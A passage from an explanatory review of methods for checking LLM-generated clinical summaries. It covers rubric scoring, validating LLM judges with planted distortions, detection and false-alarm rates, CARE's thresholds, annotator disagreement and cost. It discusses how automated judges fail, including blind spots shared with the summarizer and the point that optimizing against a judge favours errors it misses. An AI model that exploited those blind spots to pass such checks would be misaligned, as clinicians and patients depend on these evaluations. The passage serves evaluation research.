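A checklist made up mostly of trivial items can hide serious failures in the same way. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) graded three models' answers to five difficult clinical tasks. The models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. The gap is only suggestive, because there were just ten trivial criteria and the researchers kept only tasks on which the models did badly. Most of the criteria were critical, so the overall scores were low too. But if 90 of 100 criteria had been trivial, a model that met 80% of those and 32% of the critical ones would have scored about 75%.

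When a single grade is needed, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends safety caps that points earned elsewhere cannot offset. Under such a rule, a summary that omits a critical warning fails, however well it does otherwise.

### Testing each check

To validate the procedure, an evaluator can build matched pairs for each kind of distortion by copying a summary that people have verified against its source and introducing one distortion into the copy. Each kind needs its own pairs because a judge that detects an incorrect "has tested" may still overlook a missing "may". For omissions, the evaluator also has to confirm that the removed fact doesn't appear elsewhere in the copy.

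Each pair also needs a control, a harmless paraphrase that changes about as many words as the distortion does, to rule out the possibility that a check is reacting only to wording. The evaluator can then test every check on every kind of planted error. If the certainty check also reacts to changes of scope, it can still detect that something is wrong, but the profile will show the wrong kind of distortion.

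Using more pairs also makes the estimated detection rate more precise. If a check catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If it catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%.

The evaluator should report paired ranking separately from detection on single summaries, and give a false alarm rate beside the detection rate.

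*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of whether judges recognize incomplete answers from medical chatbots, shows what can go wrong without this separation. Adding worked examples to the prompt led judges to flag more answers, but they didn't get better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. One judge's F1 for incomplete answers rose from 0.07 to 0.61, while AUROC for judges with such prompts stayed between 0.49 and 0.64. Because 77% of the answers in the dataset were incomplete, a judge that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.87.

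A judge's overall agreement with people can also mislead. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, construct an example in which a judge and clinicians agree on 90 of 100 notes. The judge misses five unsafe notes and wrongly flags five safe ones. With the same 90% agreement, it catches 45 of the unsafe notes if there are 50, but none if there are only five.

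### What the error rates mean for 1,000 notes

The two best methods in Fox's study of clinical notes had detection rates of 36.9% and 24.6% for omissions, with false alarm rates of 6.2% and 2.7%. Suppose a clinic runs each method on 1,000 notes, of which 200 have an omission. This 20% rate is assumed, but it is plausible because Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes in their census of AI scribes, and they cite another study that found them in 18%.

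| | Optimizer's prompt with reasoning | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, flagged | 74 | 49 |
| Notes with an omission, missed | 126 | 151 |
| Sound notes flagged | 50 | 22 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 69% |

The prompt catches 25 more omissions than the pipeline and raises 28 more false alarms, roughly one for each extra catch. The better choice depends on how long a false alarm takes to dismiss, and the pipeline's flags are quicker to check because they name the missing fact. Both methods miss most of the omissions. About 14% of the 876 notes the prompt doesn't flag contain an omission, compared with 20% of all notes.

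If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of notes with an omission, then:

share of flags that are correct = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If *p* drops to 5%, the prompt raises 18 correct flags and 59 false ones, so fewer than one flag in four is correct. A clinic with better notes would therefore find the same detector more annoying, because a larger share of its flags would be false.

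The false alarm rates are also uncertain. The prompt's 6.2% comes from 7 flags on 112 clean notes, and Fox and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 12.3%. For 800 sound notes, that means about 25 to 98 false alarms. The same prompt, at its original setting, had much higher rates on real scribe notes. At those rates, the clinic would get 170 correct flags and up to 354 false ones.

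These figures cover only one kind of distortion. The six-step procedure includes seven checks: coverage, the four comparisons in step 4, order and support. If each check wrongly flagged 3% of sound summaries and their mistakes were independent, together they would wrongly flag about 19%. Thresholds that seem to keep false alarms low enough for each check may therefore allow too many across the whole procedure.

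### Setting thresholds for two detectors

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the choice of thresholds. It adds flags to a finished medical summary, using separate detectors for hallucination and omission. The first marks summary sentences that the source may not support, and the second marks source sentences that seem both important and missing from the summary.

For omissions, GPT-5-mini rates each source sentence five times for importance and for coverage. CARE flags the sentence if its average importance is at least τ and its average score for being missing is at least γ. To choose these thresholds, the researchers use a set of documents whose omissions GPT-5 has already labelled. For each document, the loss is:

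L = omissions that CARE did not flag / all omissions

The researchers start with the most lenient pair of thresholds and test progressively stricter ones until they can no longer show with 95% confidence that the average loss is within a chosen limit, here 15%. Of the pairs that pass, they use the one that gives reviewers the least to read. They have to set the two thresholds together, because when they set the importance threshold alone and then added an untested coverage threshold, the average loss rose to between 19% and 50%.

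Across five datasets, the average omission loss was 2% to 10%, within the limit. But to achieve this, CARE had to flag from 26% of source sentences in chest X-ray reports to 72% in biomedical articles. A reviewer who has to reread 72% of an article saves little time. The guarantee also covers only the average share of omissions missed, and 56% to 94% of the long documents still had at least one unflagged omission.

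In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. They highlighted 50.4% of the omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share with CARE rises to 79.0% if it includes every omission CARE flagged, even those the clinicians ignored. Reviews took no longer with CARE. The clinicians' edits reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE, by an automated measure. CARE showed the clinicians more omissions, but there is no evidence yet that it improved the final summaries.

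### What low human agreement means

A threshold is only as good as the labels used to set it, and people often disagree about distortions. Bedi and colleagues compared CARE's omission flags with the judgments of two clinicians on a small set of consultations. With the same thresholds, the average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels, within the 15% limit, but 21.0% by the other's.

Abou Mrad and colleagues distinguish disagreements caused by mistakes from those that reflect differences in judgment. If clinicians disagree about whether a note includes the instruction to seek emergency care, someone has made a mistake and the team should settle the answer. Whether a note is complete enough is a matter of judgment, so the team should keep the range of opinions and report where the judge falls within it.

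Judgments of certainty are mostly of the second kind. Agreement in Belem's study was only about 0.25, so one person's label is a poor standard for a detector. More annotators help. If the agreement of 0.25 is treated as the reliability *r* of one person's rating, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* people:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Three annotators would reach 0.50, and it would take 12 to reach 0.80. Averaging smooths out careless answers but doesn't remove real differences of opinion. An evaluator should therefore report results separately for pairs on which people agreed and pairs on which they split, and avoid tuning a threshold on the split pairs, because a detector marked wrong there may only have matched the minority's judgment. Planted distortions avoid part of this problem because the evaluator knows what changed, but people may still disagree about whether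 the change matters.

Instructions can affect labels more than the choice of annotator does. In the census of AI scribes, Fox's team had one model review 1,295 suspected errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Readers therefore need the exact instructions to interpret a published error rate.

### Cost and shared blind spots

Zhou's team spent about $2,300 to write and evaluate 50,400 summaries, or under five cents each. Fox's two methods cost about $0.05 and $0.45 per note, but the true difference is probably smaller, because the lower price appears to cover a single run of the optimizer's prompt, while the 36.9% detection rate comes from a majority vote across three runs. CARE cost an estimated $0.87 per document on the longest hospital records.

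Deciding which facts matter accounts for 71% of the pipeline's cost and most of CARE's on long records. An evaluator who compares several summaries of one source can list and grade the facts once, which cut the pipeline's cost to $0.14 per note in Fox's study. For everyday use, a developer could run the support check on every summary and keep the full procedure for those that affect a medical, legal or financial decision.

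More seriously, the judge may share the summarizer's biases. If both models treat "suggests" and "shows" as equivalent, the judge will approve the change that the summarizer tends to make. Zhou and colleagues kept their judges separate from the models under test, but all three judges they used for the rankings came from model families that were also ranked. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 graded summaries by DeepSeek-V3.

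Bedi and colleagues measured a related risk by adding errors to the labels used to set CARE's hallucination threshold and making those errors coincide with the judge's own mistakes. The share of documents with an unflagged hallucination rose above the 15% limit on three datasets, reaching 27% on one. CARE uses GPT-5 for the labels and GPT-5-mini as the judge, so some of their mistakes are likely to coincide.

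A judge from another family helps, but different families can make the same mistakes. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a pediatric system in which the judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. They also warn that the problem gets worse when developers use a judge's scores to choose prompts or train models, because this favors errors the judge misses.

They recommend that people review a random sample of unflagged outputs without seeing the judge's verdict, which could bias them. In a study of mammograms, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. In the example of 1,000 notes, a reviewer who reads 100 that the optimizer's prompt left unflagged should find an omission in about 14. If the reviewer finds only two or three, either omissions are rarer than assumed or the reviewer is missing them too.
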